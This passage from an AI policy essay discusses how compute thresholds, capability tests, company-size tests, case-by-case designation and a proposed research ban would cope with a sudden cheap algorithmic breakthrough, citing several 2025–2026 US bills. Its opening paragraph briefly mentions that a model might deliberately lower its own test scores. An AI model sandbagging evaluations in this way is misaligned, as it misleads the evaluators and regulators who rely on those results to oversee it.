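Capability tests directly measure the abilities the law is meant to address, but Heim and Koessler prefer to use them as a second step because they are expensive and easy to get wrong. A tester can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, since a differently worded prompt may bring the ability out. A developer can choose tests that suit it, and either the developer or the model might deliberately lower the model's scores. Tests also come too late to protect a model from theft during training.

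Testing has become harder since then. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes recent models that keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever had in training. An evaluator with a modest budget might find nothing alarming in a model that becomes dangerous when someone uses a hundred times more compute on each question.

One compromise is effective compute, which converts a model's performance into the compute that older methods would have needed for it. HRM-Text matched Gopher on MMLU, so by that test its effective compute equals Gopher's, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That would put it above the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, although its actual compute is a hundred times below that threshold. A different benchmark would give a different figure, which is one of the reasons Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use this measure. It also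 reveals how good a company's methods are, which companies would rather keep secret.

Still, a rough version could be useful. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer reports. The check is meant to catch cheating, but it would also flag a real breakthrough. Running a few standard tests on every widely downloaded model would cost very little compared with a full evaluation. This seems the most practical remedy for a sudden breakthrough, although it works only once the model is public or its developer has published scores.

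The late-2026 bills in Congress rely heavily on evaluation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally.

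All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Of the remedies discussed here, the SAFE AI Act would catch a breakthrough earliest if it happened at a company that already hosts evaluators. It would do much less about a start-up that nobody had thought to evaluate. Most of its measures would also take 18 months to start, which is enough time for drift alone to make a compute threshold wrong by a factor of 5 to 89.

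### Regulating developers instead of models

A law can also ask who trained the model. American legislators have moved in this direction, mainly to protect small companies. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him questioning whether rules should depend on computation at all, rather than on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which does depend on computation but adds a test of the company's size. New York's RAISE Act and the first version of the FRONTIER Act use the same combination:

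| Law or bill | Which models count | Which developers have the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | more than 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | more than 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | more than 10^26 operations | $50 million in revenue, and $1 billion spent on AI development over 36 months |

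The FRONTIER Act figures come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office, and those for the company test come from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

In all three, the company test is added to the compute test, so it can only shrink the group that the law covers. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 53's sponsors raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the definitions, all to satisfy opponents. A state agency is to recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The law could therefore gradually become outdated, and it does nothing about a sudden breakthrough. A start-up that matched the frontier with 10^22 FLOP would have used one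 ten-thousandth of the compute threshold, and its first product might have no revenue.

New York's legislature originally tried to cover smaller models too. The version of RAISE that it passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. HRM-Text, which was partly distilled, cost $1,472, far below that threshold.

A company test could do more if it replaced the compute test, because every model from a large AI company would then face the rules, however little compute it used. The rules would cover the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP and any breakthrough made first at a leading laboratory, where Pilz, Heim and Brown would expect it. They would also cover harmless models from large companies, so the law would need a way to exempt those quickly.

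A company test based on spending would cover a research company like Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence sooner than one based on revenue, because such a company can spend heavily for years before it earns $500 million a year. The July text of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, so it includes the failed experiments and exploratory research that official counts of training compute leave out.

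Counting users is worse for this purpose. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over the previous twelve months. A new service would reach that average only once its monthly user counts added up to 300 million, which would take three months even if it had 100 million users from its first day.

None of these tests would cover a hobbyist or a ten-person start-up, and they aren't meant to. If Byrnes is right, rules for large developers are nearly useless against the danger he describes. But the tests would improve on today's thresholds if new abilities appear at the frontier first.

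### Designating models case by case

The remaining option within ordinary law is to let officials apply the strict rules to a model that the general test has missed, as the European Commission can. In principle this can cover small models, since officials can act on any evidence they like. But developers can't tell in advance whether the rules will apply to them, and officials need the staff and expertise to make a decision that will stand up in court.

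A sudden breakthrough would be hard to detect in time, because the usual sources of early warning are all tied to large developers. SB 53 protects whistleblowers only at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A chemist at a start-up who worried about its small model would have to rely on general employment law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's failed 2024 bill would also have put duties on companies that provide computing power, whereas SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers. Even that bill would probably not have helped, because a customer who rents ten chips for a month looks like thousands of others.

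Once someone notices a problem with a model, regulators need to act quickly. Almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model, but these would be no better than an EU recall at retrieving downloaded copies.

### Limiting research as well as compute

All of these remedies apply only once a dangerous model exists, or at least once somebody has started training it. The most drastic proposal is meant to prevent anyone from discovering the algorithm. In November 2025, Peter Barnett and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence before they know how to do it safely. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring, and require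 owners of more than about 16 H100s to keep them where inspectors can check how they are used.

Under these rules, GPT-3 would need monitoring and Google's 2022 model PaLM would be illegal. HRM-Text would escape both the compute and chip rules because its training took 10^21 FLOP and exactly 16 chips. A system that took 2 × 10^22 FLOP would also escape monitoring if its developer used Byrnes's ten H100s and didn't report the run.

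For this reason the draft also restricts research, including work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Without these restrictions, a fixed compute cap, like any other compute threshold, would allow more capable models over time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much after four years as 8 × 10^25 FLOP does today. Barnett's own study of past innovations also suggests that a cap alone is not enough, since a strict limit on compute would have blocked only about half of them, and not the transformer.

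If countries could enforce it, a ban on research into better learning algorithms would be the only remedy that made a sudden breakthrough less likely instead of reacting to one. The strongest objection is that it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but researchers may need only a whiteboard and eight chips to develop a better algorithm. Finding secret research would mean watching researchers through interviews, informants or surveillance, and many people who accept limits on data centres would not accept that. A ban could also drive the work to countries outside the agreement or to people who don't publish, so regulators would know less about how close anyone was to a breakthrough.

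The restrictions would do harm even if everybody obeyed them, because research into efficient training also makes AI cheaper to use and lets universities study models they couldn't otherwise afford. Separating this work from the dangerous kind would be very hard, because nobody knows what the dangerous algorithm looks like. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that further progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

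Milder versions have begun to appear in American policy. The newsletter Import AI describes seven strategies for the United States, including a "verifiable global halt to AI development above specified thresholds". The SAFE AI Act would let a government testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. That power could slow the search for better algorithms inside the largest companies, but a small group with a few chips could still carry on.
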